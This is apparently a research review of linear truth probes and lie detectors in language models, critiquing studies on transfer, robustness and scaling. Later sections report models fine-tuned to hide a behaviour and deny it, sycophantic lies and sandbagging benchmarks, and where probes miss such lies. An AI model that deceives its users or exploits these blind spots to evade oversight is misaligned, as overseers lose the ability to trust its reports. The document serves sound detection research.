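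Probe size may also matter. The first layer of Azaria and Mitchell's network has about a million weights, but the network had fewer than 5,000 training sentences on trivia. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used logistic regression on activations averaged over the whole response. Limiting the probes' capacity reduced the gap in AUROC between training and test data from 0.09–0.20 to about 0.01. One probe worked on responses from six different models, and leaving a model out of the training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.02. The probe checks whether a document supplied with the question supports the response, not whether the response is true, but the result suggests that a simple probe can work on text written by a model.

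### Transfer between question-answering tasks

Orgad and colleagues are much less optimistic about using one probe for every task. They trained probes on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and tested each probe on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5. However, Orgad and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, so a probe that ranked every answer backwards would have got a perfect score. Someone using the probe on a new task would not know to reverse its output.

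Even with this generous scoring, the transferred probes rarely did better than the model's own output scores. Orgad and colleagues suspect earlier studies overstated how well probes generalize because they left out this comparison. They conclude that models have several representations of truthfulness, each tied to a particular skill.

The exceptions matter for template datasets because one of them is a template dataset. Probes transferred fairly well among TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and a set of film questions that all follow the template "Who acted as [figure name] in the movie [movie name]?" Orgad and colleagues included the film questions to test whether transfer depends more on a dataset's variety or on the type of error. Here, the shared need to recall facts seems to have mattered more than the difference in variety.

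Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found the same pattern with seven datasets in Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) but did not transfer well between those sets and the biology and mathematics data.

They also compared the probes' directions with cosine similarity,

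θ₁·θ₂ / (|θ₁||θ₂|),

which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity between TriviaQA and Natural Questions was above 0.7, and most other pairs were below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call the latter near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of the activations they used, two random directions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.4 would indicate a good deal in common.

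Low similarity is also weak evidence that two probes detect different things. In the invented example of a plain and a corrected probe, both directions came from the same labelled data, yet their similarity was only 0.64. The transfer scores are better evidence. Across pairs of datasets, similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with how well probes transferred, so it explained about a third of the variation. Azizian and colleagues treat low similarity as the cause of the failures, but other causes, such as the different baselines of each task, could explain much of the remaining variation. In their plots, activations clustered much more clearly by task than by whether the answer was right.

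Training on more tasks did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh alone. Neither a weighted sum of the six directions nor a larger network with 16 sub-probes matched the probe trained on the seventh. Azizian and colleagues then tried adjusting the threshold to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a new task. The ordinary threshold accepted 34% of them on average, and far more on some tasks. The most conservative method accepted 9% but also rejected about three quarters of the right answers.

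These failures mostly occur when a probe is applied across fact recall and a different kind of task, such as arithmetic. True-False and TriviaQA both depend on recall, so a difference in task does not convincingly explain the low trivia scores. The half-right selection, the choice of token and the weakness of the two models are more plausible explanations.

### Newer models

Servedio and colleagues used OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7B, which were old by the time they published in 2025, and they say that larger models might do better. This is more likely given that Bao and colleagues found that true and false statements barely separated on most topics in Llama-2-7B.

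*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions fitted to school science questions, biology exam questions and TruthfulQA in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B. No pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero. This supports Azizian and colleagues' findings on differences between tasks, although the models are no larger than theirs.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) covers 12 models, up to Llama-3-70B and including the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, on four sets of factual questions. It measures how a probe's predictions change when the flow of information from the question's key words is blocked, and distinguishes cases where the truthfulness signal depends on the question from cases where it comes from the generated answer itself. Servedio and colleagues' datasets keep the answer sentences but drop the questions, so a probe that sees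 only those sentences may lose any signal that depended on the question.

Neither study repeats the test on half-right answers. Small models also remain common in this research. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), for example, looks for individual neurons that distinguish true from false answers and uses three models with seven or eight billion parameters. A fair repeat of the trivia experiment would use a recent, larger model, keep the question in the model's context, apply the probe to the answer's tokens, and report how often the probe ranks a right answer above a wrong one to the same question.

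## Changing the wording while keeping the meaning

When a probe trained on sentences about cities does badly on trivia answers, the cause could be the facts, the topic or the wording, since all three have changed. Several researchers have isolated the effect of wording by changing only the form of a set of statements. The model has learned just as many of the facts, and the labels stay the same (or all reverse, with negation), so a lower score should come from the new form.

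Researchers can score the altered statements with a frozen probe or a retrained one. A frozen probe is trained only on the original wording. It can fail because the activations no longer separate true statements from false ones, or because they now separate them along a different direction. A retrained probe is trained on the altered statements, so it can learn a new direction. If it fails too, the activations have probably become less informative, at least to that kind of probe. The frozen probe is the relevant test for a working lie detector, while the retrained probe gives better evidence about what the model represents.

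### Typos, Yoda and French

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained their probes on every version of the text. They wanted to know whether a model's knowledge survives as statements look less like its training data, and they argue that a frozen probe cannot be used to test this. They altered statements from the True-False dataset and question–answer pairs from MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that often need some reasoning.

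They added between one and five typos to each statement, or inserted stray punctuation as rarely as every 25 characters or as often as every five. In other versions they changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"), negated the statement, or machine-translated it into French or Spanish.

For each version, they trained Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network and a linear probe, and tested both on held-out statements. They also used P(True), which involves no probe. This method shows the model six worked examples, asks whether a new statement is correct, and divides the probability of the answer "correct" by the combined probability of "correct" and "incorrect".

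On the unaltered True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. This was an easier test than Azaria and Mitchell's, because every topic appeared in the training data. AUROC then fell as typos, punctuation and odd word order made the text less expected.

Haller and colleagues summarize the decline by plotting the AUROC for each version of a dataset against its average perplexity and fitting a straight line. A more negative slope means that AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises. The table gives the slopes for the neural network on all four datasets, and for P(True) on True-False.

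| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU | P(True), True-False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 | −0.70 |
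| OLMo 7B, base | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B, instruction-tuned | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 | −0.08 |

Nearly all the slopes are negative. The exceptions are some of the slopes for Gemma models and one for P(True) in OLMo 7B. But a flat slope doesn't always mean a robust representation, since a probe that does no better than chance on the original text can't get much worse. Haller and colleagues leave Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, as its AUROC on the original text was only 0.59.

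The MMLU column covers 11 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. With a separate line for each subject, the slopes in Llama 3.1 8B are around −2 for the three history subjects, which have very long questions, and range from −0.48 to −1.01 for the other eight. The history questions may therefore account for much of this model's steep MMLU slope.

Gaps in the model's knowledge do not explain the decline. Haller and colleagues repeated the MMLU analysis using only the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in the ordinary multiple-choice test. AUROC was higher on this subset, but it fell at least as fast (slope −0.67, versus −0.53 for the full set).

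### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity

Haller and colleagues use perplexity to estimate how unusual a statement is because they can't check most models' training data. OLMo's training data is public, so they counted how often each statement's six-token sequences occur in it and compared the counts with perplexity across the versions of True-False. The correlation was −0.69, so the two measures share about half of their variation. AUROC also fell as the sequences became rarer, which is some evidence that the main result doesn't depend on the use of perplexity.

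The sizes of the slopes are harder to trust. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but with one predictor a fully standardized slope equals the correlation, which can't go below −1. A slope of −5.30 must be on another scale, and on most other scales the slope depends on how much a model's perplexity rises as well as how much its AUROC falls.

Suppose that typos lower the truth probe's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.76 in each of two models. Perplexity rises from 30 to 130 in the smaller model and from 10 to 50 in the larger one. The slope of AUROC against perplexity is then 2.5 times as steep for the larger model, although both probes lost the same amount of AUROC.

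Subjects that start with low perplexity should be familiar to the model, yet they are often the least robust. This surprised Haller and colleagues, but the same arithmetic may explain it. Professional medicine has an average perplexity of 5 and a slope of −2.25, while electrical engineering has a perplexity of 19 and a slope of −0.20. If typos tripled perplexity in both subjects, it would rise by 10 in medicine and by almost 40 in engineering, so the same fall in AUROC would give medicine a slope about four times as steep. Medicine's AUROC can also fall further, because it starts at 0.77 and engineering's at 0.64. Haller and colleagues infer that more training data on a subject may do little for robustness, but these slopes are weak evidence for that.

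Translation lowered AUROC more than its effect on perplexity would suggest. French and Spanish statements had no higher perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B than English ones, so unfamiliar text can't fully explain the drops in AUROC.

### Do the changes keep the meaning?

Some of the altered statements may no longer have the right label. If five typos are placed at random among the 34 characters of "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", there is roughly a one in seven chance that one of them alters the 1, which would leave the statement false or meaningless. In "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", changing one letter can produce the false symbol Tm. Retraining the probe can't fix this, because some of the training and test labels are wrong.

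Machine translation can also introduce errors. Bürger and colleagues found that their truth direction, fitted to English statements, still worked on German ones in a similar Llama model, which is difficult to reconcile with a large fall in performance for retrained probes on French and Spanish. One possible reason for the difference is that they translated a small selection of simple statements, whereas True-False also has clumsy ones, which machine translation could easily garble.

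Haller and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely write with a stray punctuation mark every five characters. They chose such changes to move statements away from the training data. They would have preferred natural but unusual paraphrases, but these are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Mishra and colleagues came closer to such paraphrases by rewriting medical questions as clinical notes or internet slang, and AUROC also fell on the rewritten questions.

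The choice of layer may exaggerate the drops as well. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for the unaltered statements and used it for every altered version. A model may need more layers to identify a misspelled word before it can represent whether the statement is true. If so, a probe at a later layer would do better on the misspelled statements.

### The largest model's steep decline

Llama 3.1 70B has the steepest slope on True-False, and Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make representations less robust. This seems to conflict with Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes transfer better in larger models.

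Transfer tests apply a frozen probe to clean text to check whether two datasets share a direction. Haller and colleagues instead retrain probes on damaged text, and their slopes measure how fast true and false statements become inseparable as perplexity rises. A large model could represent truth along one direction for many topics and still lose the distinction quickly when the text is damaged.

The evidence for an effect of scale is also weak. The three smaller Llama models show no steady trend, and the slope for OLMo 7B, which has a tenth as many parameters as the 70B model, is nearly as steep as the 70B model's. The 70B model probably also assigns higher probability to ordinary text than the smaller models do, which would steepen its slope for the reason given above.

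The choice of layers is another possible cause. Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, as well as the eighth layer from the end and the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this covers the second half of the model fairly well. The 70B model has 80 layers, so they tested nothing between layer 28 and the eighth layer from the end.

The P(True) results are the best reason to doubt that the 70B model's knowledge is more fragile than the 8B model's. The slope of P(True) on True-False is −0.37 in the 70B model and −0.64 in the 8B model, so the larger model is more robust on this measure. Within the 70B model, P(True) and the neural network are compared on the same perplexity scale, but the network's slope is four times as steep. If the model can still judge many of the altered statements, the information is probably somewhere in its activations, and the probe fails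 to detect it.

### Why negation did almost no harm

Frozen probes trained on affirmative statements often score false negated statements above true ones. Haller and colleagues found that negation had almost no effect on AUROC for either kind of retrained probe in Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that the earlier failure came from the trained probe rather than the model's representations.

Bürger and colleagues' formula predicts both results. A mass-mean probe trained on negated statements finds the direction 2(t_G − t_P) instead of 2(t_G + t_P), and its score for a negated statement, apart from a constant, is

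2τ|t_G − t_P|².

The retrained probe's score for negated statements is positive for true ones and negative for false ones unless t_G and t_P are identical. In the earlier example with t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 3), the frozen probe gave "Paris is not in Japan" a score of −10 and "Paris is not in France" a score of 10, so both scores had the wrong sign. The retrained direction is (4, −6), which gives scores of 26 and −26, the same margin as for the affirmative sentences.

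The retrained probe would succeed even if the model had no general truth direction (t_G = 0), because it could learn that a close association between Paris and France now means "false". Haller and colleagues are therefore right that negation leaves the information available, but their result can't show that the model represents truth the same way in affirmative and negated statements. Testing that requires a frozen probe or one trained on both kinds of statement.

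P(True) got noticeably worse on negated statements, although their perplexity was no higher. The word "not" made the model's judgement worse in a way that a retrained probe couldn't detect.

### Frozen probes and paraphrases

Two experiments that tested frozen probes on paraphrases had nearly opposite results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests an "honesty direction" fitted to TruthfulQA questions in five models. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original wording and between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 paraphrased questions. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back.

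Such a complete collapse after such a small change suggests that the direction depended on the exact wording. But these models had been fine-tuned on incorrect answers, which may have created a feature tied to the training questions. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about near-perfect scores than as evidence about ordinary truth probes.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 for probes trained on answers in their original wording and tested on reworded answers to new questions. This was a 7.2% drop, which implies an AUROC of about 0.998 before the drop. However, the rewording mostly meant adding an opening such as "To be precise" or "Simply put". The answer itself stayed the same and still came last, so this was a much easier test than one with real paraphrases.

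### Asking the model to judge the statement

The text around a statement can change the direction that a probe learns, even if the statement itself stays the same. Poulis and colleagues compared probes for bare statements with probes for the same statements in a prompt that begins "Is the following correct?" and ends "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were almost at right angles for simple statements about cities, including negated statements and statements joined with "and". Different wordings of the instruction produced very similar directions.

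They then took the probes trained on bare statements, froze them, and scored them on activations from the prompts with the instruction. For arithmetic, such as "37 + 15 = 52", AUROC dropped sharply in the layers where probes first work on bare equations, then partly recovered in later layers. Most factual tasks showed a similar drop. But for affirmative and negated statements about cities, the frozen probes failed in only a few layers and then recovered.

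Two directions can therefore be nearly perpendicular and still classify the same statements well if true and false statements differ along several directions at once. This is another reason not to treat low cosine similarity as proof that a probe will fail.

Arithmetic may be more fragile because truth accounts for so little of the variance in its activations. At layer 25, the truth direction explains 17% of the variance for affirmative statements about cities but only 1% for one-step equations. A shift in activations that barely affects the truth signal for cities could easily obscure it for equations.

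The instruction helped when Poulis and colleagues used it in both training and testing. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple statements about cities, where they had limited success without the instruction. They still failed on statements that require counting cities, whatever the prompt. In the two Gemma models, the instruction mainly helped probes transfer from counting tasks to simple statements instead.

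#### The word "Answer"

Poulis and colleagues tested which part of the prompt caused the change. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. But when they kept the question and removed "Answer:", the direction was close to the one for bare statements. Asking whether the statement is correct is therefore not enough to cause the change.

They also kept "Answer:" and replaced the question with another sentence, such as "Green table running bright." The direction again moved away from the one for bare statements, though less than it did with the question, and transfer did not improve. The full effect therefore seems to depend on both the question and the cue.

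One explanation is that the probe detects the "yes" or "no" the model is about to output when "Answer:" follows a question about correctness. That would explain why the directions are similar across different instructions and why the probe transfers from equations to cities, since both tasks call for the same kind of answer. It would also make the probe less useful as a lie detector, because much of what it detected would be available from the model's answer.

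In conversations, a fixed ending also seems to help by making the text just before the probed token the same each time. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) trains probes on short conversations and tests them on longer ones. Transfer improved when every conversation ended with a request to classify it for truth and lies. A request to count its letters helped less, but was still better than no closing phrase.

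### From multiple choice to conversation

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a truth probe to check whether a model believed false facts they had implanted in it. For example, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. If the model really believes this, a probe should classify the inverse cube law as true and the inverse square law as false.

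They trained the probe on 200 true and false multiple-choice items in a chat format, built from DBpedia14, a dataset of encyclopedia entries sorted into categories. The probe also worked well on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements. They then applied it to the implanted facts in two formats. In the multiple-choice version, the model's reply is a single letter that selects one of the two laws. In the conversational version, the reply states the law in a sentence. The probe reads the last token of the reply in both versions.

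On the multiple-choice version, the probe usually classified the false facts as true, whether Slocum and colleagues had implanted them with synthetic documents or a persuasive prompt. The effect was smaller on the conversational version. Taken alone, this might suggest that the model's new beliefs are weaker in conversation.

Slocum and colleagues found that in conversation, the probe often classified the false facts as true even in the unmodified model, which had no implanted facts. They therefore suspect that the probe generalizes less well to this format, so the moderate scores are weak evidence of what the modified models believe. Some of the false facts were plausible, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended, and the unmodified model may have accepted a few of them. But both formats used the same facts, so plausibility alone would also have raised the unmodified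 model's multiple-choice scores.

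## Training on more varied statements

If a probe trained on one kind of statement fails on another, an obvious remedy is to train it on both. Adding negated statements to the training data helps probes handle negation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried the same remedy on ten kinds of truth and lying. They argue that earlier researchers drew too strong a conclusion from failed transfer, because a probe trained on one domain can miss a truth direction that the model shares across domains.

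### Five kinds of truth

Their main dataset, FLEED, covers fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional truth.

| Type | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", about a wrong action | "This is not wrong", about the same action |
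| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each type except the ethical one, which uses 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset. For the empirical statements, the researchers prompted Gemini for simple, uncontroversial and widely known facts on a range of subjects. Gemini then made false versions by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information, and the researchers removed ambiguous statements by hand. FLEED therefore has varied sentences without most of common_claim's doubtful labels, a combination few earlier test sets offered.

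Ying and colleagues fitted logistic regression to activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over each statement's tokens. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out statements of its own type, and probes transferred well among the five types. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The scores slightly overstate performance because the researchers chose the layer and the type of probe by how well probes transferred between these same datasets. Still, the results show that probes can work on varied wording when the facts are easy.

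The word "not" may have helped as a surface cue. Gemini wrote the true statements first and added "not" only to make them false, so in four of the five types the word appears mostly in false statements. Marks and Tegmark's negated datasets contain equal numbers of true and false sentences with "not", which removes this cue. A text-only classifier like Garg's would show how much the cue matters here.

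The fictional statements also make it less clear what "truth" means. A probe that classifies "Peter Pan can fly" as true could be tracking truth within a story or what people usually write about Peter Pan, but it is not tracking literal truth, because nobody can fly like him.

### Where transfer failed

The same probes did little better than guessing on two datasets about lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

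For the first, on sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then repeated each question with a message from a supposed expert who favoured one answer. The model switched to the expert's answer on 8.5% of the questions. The researchers count these switches as lies and pair each one with a case where the same expert endorsed the model's original answer.

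Some of the switches may have been honest. The model switched more often when it was less confident, and deferring to a professor is reasonable when one is unsure. Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model had given its original answer a probability above 50%, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The second dataset, on expectation-inverted lying, puts statements from True-False after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers label true statements as lies and false ones as honest. A probe that perfectly detected factual truth would therefore have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly detected whether the model had met the user's expectation would have an AUROC of 1. A score near 0.55 means the probe reliably detected neither. Using factual labels instead would only change the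 score to about 0.45.

A probe trained on the inverted dataset and tested on FLEED had an AUROC of about 0.28, meaning that it scored the false statement higher in roughly 72% of true–false pairs. It had therefore partly learned factual truth with the labels swapped, and reversing its output would make it a mediocre truth probe.

The failure on sycophancy may be related to the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. In the base versions of Llama's 70B and 8B models, before this training, probes trained on the four non-ethical FLEED types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only with a stronger limit on the size of the probe's weights.

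### What a joint probe can show

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It performed well on every domain, roughly matching the best single-domain probe. They conclude that the model has general truth directions, which the single-domain probes had not recovered.

This does not follow, because a joint probe can succeed even when the domains share nothing. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the table gives the average difference between true and false statements in three invented domains. The joint probe uses the mass-mean method and trains only on domains A and B.

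| | No shared feature | A shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Difference in B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, −2, 0) |
| Difference in C | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |
| Probe trained on A, tested on B | Guesses | Reverses the order |
| Joint probe tested on A and B | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Joint probe tested on C | Guesses | Succeeds |

In the first case, the joint probe adds two unrelated features together. In the second, the features peculiar to A and B cancel, leaving the first number, which all three domains share. We can't tell these cases apart by testing on A and B. Activations have more than enough dimensions for a probe to succeed in the first way. Those in the 70B model have 8,192, and although Ying and colleagues estimate that most of the variation lies in fewer than 200 dimensions, a probe trained on their data has only ten domains to fit.

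The deciding test is to train the probe on all domains but one and score it on the one left out. Ying and colleagues report no such scores. They also leave unclear whether the joint training data included the three existing benchmarks they tested the probe on, which cover insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lying in role-play. The probe trained on definitions is better evidence of a shared direction than the joint probe, because it transferred to empirical facts without having seen any in training.

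The joint probe has to accept a true statement after an ordinary prompt and flag one after the dishonest prompt. Because it succeeds on the inverted dataset, it cannot be tracking factual truth alone. This may make it a better honesty probe, but it would be unsuitable for testing whether an encyclopedia entry is correct.

Ying and colleagues looked for narrower directions by repeatedly fitting a direction to all the domains together and removing it from the activations. The first five directions were orthogonal to one another, and each did well across the domains. They then removed these, along with others shared by groups of domains, and fitted directions to one domain at a time. Most of the single-domain directions still worked in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere.

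In another experiment, the researchers erased all the linear information about one FLEED type and retrained the probes. The new probes remained near-perfect on their own types but transferred to only some of the others. This is good evidence that groups of domains share features, and it makes it less likely that all domains share a single truth direction. The researchers call this range from general to specific directions a "spectrum".

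The general direction was also less useful for changing the model's answers. On factual questions from SimpleQA, shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along domain-specific directions raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while shifting them along the general direction lowered the odds by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. This is the first case in the table. If they are right, there is less reason to expect success on an unseen domain.

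An earlier study by Liu and colleagues, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), is more encouraging about unseen tasks. According to Ying and colleagues, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on data unlike their training data, while training on more than 40 varied datasets gave robust transfer across tasks. Their summary omits the accuracy of the probe trained on many datasets, so it doesn't show how much of the loss the extra variety recovered. Azizian and colleagues had less success when they trained on six datasets and tested on a seventh. The difference could come from the number of datasets or from how closely the test tasks resembled the training tasks.

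### Comparing directions by their scores

Azizian and colleagues also found that the cosine similarity of two probes' directions was only a moderate guide to transfer. Ying and colleagues blame the measure. In their own data, most pairs of directions had a similarity near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly, and similarity explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. They replaced it with

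w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This gives little weight to dimensions in which the activations barely vary, and it explained 98% of the variation.

The figure is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and separates its true and false statements almost perfectly, so any probe with closely matching scores must also separate them well. The new measure therefore doesn't explain why a probe transfers, but it adds to the evidence that a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that truth directions are separate.

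### More examples from the same templates

Variety is expensive, and templates can supply almost unlimited examples. Wu and Wei measured what those examples buy, using their Wikidata statements and models from five families. They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. For the Qwen2.5 models, with N billion parameters and D training labels, they fitted

error = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400/(3,400 + D√N), where F = 0.15 × N^(−0.22).

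With no labels, the error is 0.5, or guessing. As labels accumulate, it falls towards a floor, F, that depends only on the size of the model. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the floor by about 14%. The formula gives these AUROCs for a probe that reads every layer and token:

| Training labels | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
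| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

These are fitted values, which typically miss the measurements by about 0.03 and once by 0.115. The pattern is still clear. Going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 helps a great deal, and the last 900,000 labels do almost nothing. A probe with a thousand labels may therefore look weak only because it needs more training data, particularly if it is a large probe on a small model. (A simple probe on the last token gets close to its own floor with fewer labels.)

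The floor may not be due to a flaw in the probe, because Wu and Wei's statements include obscure facts that the model may not have learned. Even a perfect probe would have an AUROC of 0.90 if the 7B model had learned between 55% and 80% of the facts, with the exact share depending on how the probe scored the rest. Probes could likewise do better on larger models because those models have learned more facts, have a clearer truth direction, or both.

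Wu and Wei's test templates never appear in training, which makes their test harder than one that puts new cities into a template used in training. But each test statement joins a subject to an object with a fixed phrase, and the curves don't show whether the millionth example would help on common_claim. Wu and Wei also put their facts into ten styles of conversation in which an assistant agrees with a user's claim, but they treat this as a separate task with its own probes.

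### Statements the model cannot settle

Training a probe on more true and false examples doesn't help it classify a statement about which the model has no information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a third class, "neither", which covers this case. A statement is true to a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough to pass a threshold, and false if the knowledge supports its negation that strongly. Otherwise, it is neither true nor false to the model, regardless of whether it is actually true.

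If both thresholds are 90%, for instance, a model whose knowledge gives a statement 60% support and its negation 40% has no settled answer. A middling score from an ordinary probe doesn't identify such cases, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be poor.

Their probe, sAwMIL, also drops the assumption that the last token carries all the information. It treats a statement as a bag of token activations and learns in three steps:

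1. It fits a linear classifier on the assumption that a positive bag contains at least one informative token, without being told which.
2. It relabels the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only in the part of the sentence that settles the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that part is "Latvia".
3. It fits a second linear classifier to the relabelled tokens.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do this three times, to separate each of the true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, and combine the three scores into probabilities. A final calibration step returns a set of possible labels, sized to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The set can hold two labels when the probe's result is uncertain, or none when the statement is too unusual. That guarantee depends on new statements resembling the calibration statements, which they don't in a transfer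 test.

One study tested 16 open models on statements about cities, drugs and word meanings. Common probing methods did not find a reliable direction that transferred, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. The signals for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, and statements that were neither true nor false had their own signal. These last two results suggest that placing every statement on a single line from false to true loses information.

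The "neither" examples limit how much this training helps with uncurated text. They are about invented things, such as the city of Staakess, so a probe could learn to spot made-up names instead of missing knowledge. It might then fail on a real city such as Bissau, whose name a model might have seen often without learning its country. CommonClaim's "neither" label includes opinions and vague claims about familiar subjects, so there is no obvious reason to expect a probe trained on invented names to label "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" correctly. The training datasets also use templates, so they broaden the set of labels much more than the range of sentences.

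### Lies learned in training

A model lies only when what it says differs from what it believes, so a lie detector has a different target from a factual truth probe, though the two are often built from the same data. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested a probe trained on True-False statements, with system prompts that encouraged honesty or deception. On prompted lies about trivia in 31 models, its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.84. Replacing the training data with a more varied set lowered the median to 0.81, though accuracy rose sharply in some models and fell sharply in others.

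They then fine-tuned Qwen models to hide a belief or behaviour. For example, one model wrote French as though the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On 13 such models, the True-False probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on prompted lies from the original Qwen models. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a badly placed threshold.

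A second probe, which reads the model's yes-or-no reply to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used that same reasoning to check that the hidden beliefs existed.

The True-False probe had trouble with this kind of lie whether fine-tuning or a prompt produced it. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same secrecy about gender, that probe still performed close to chance, while the "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85.
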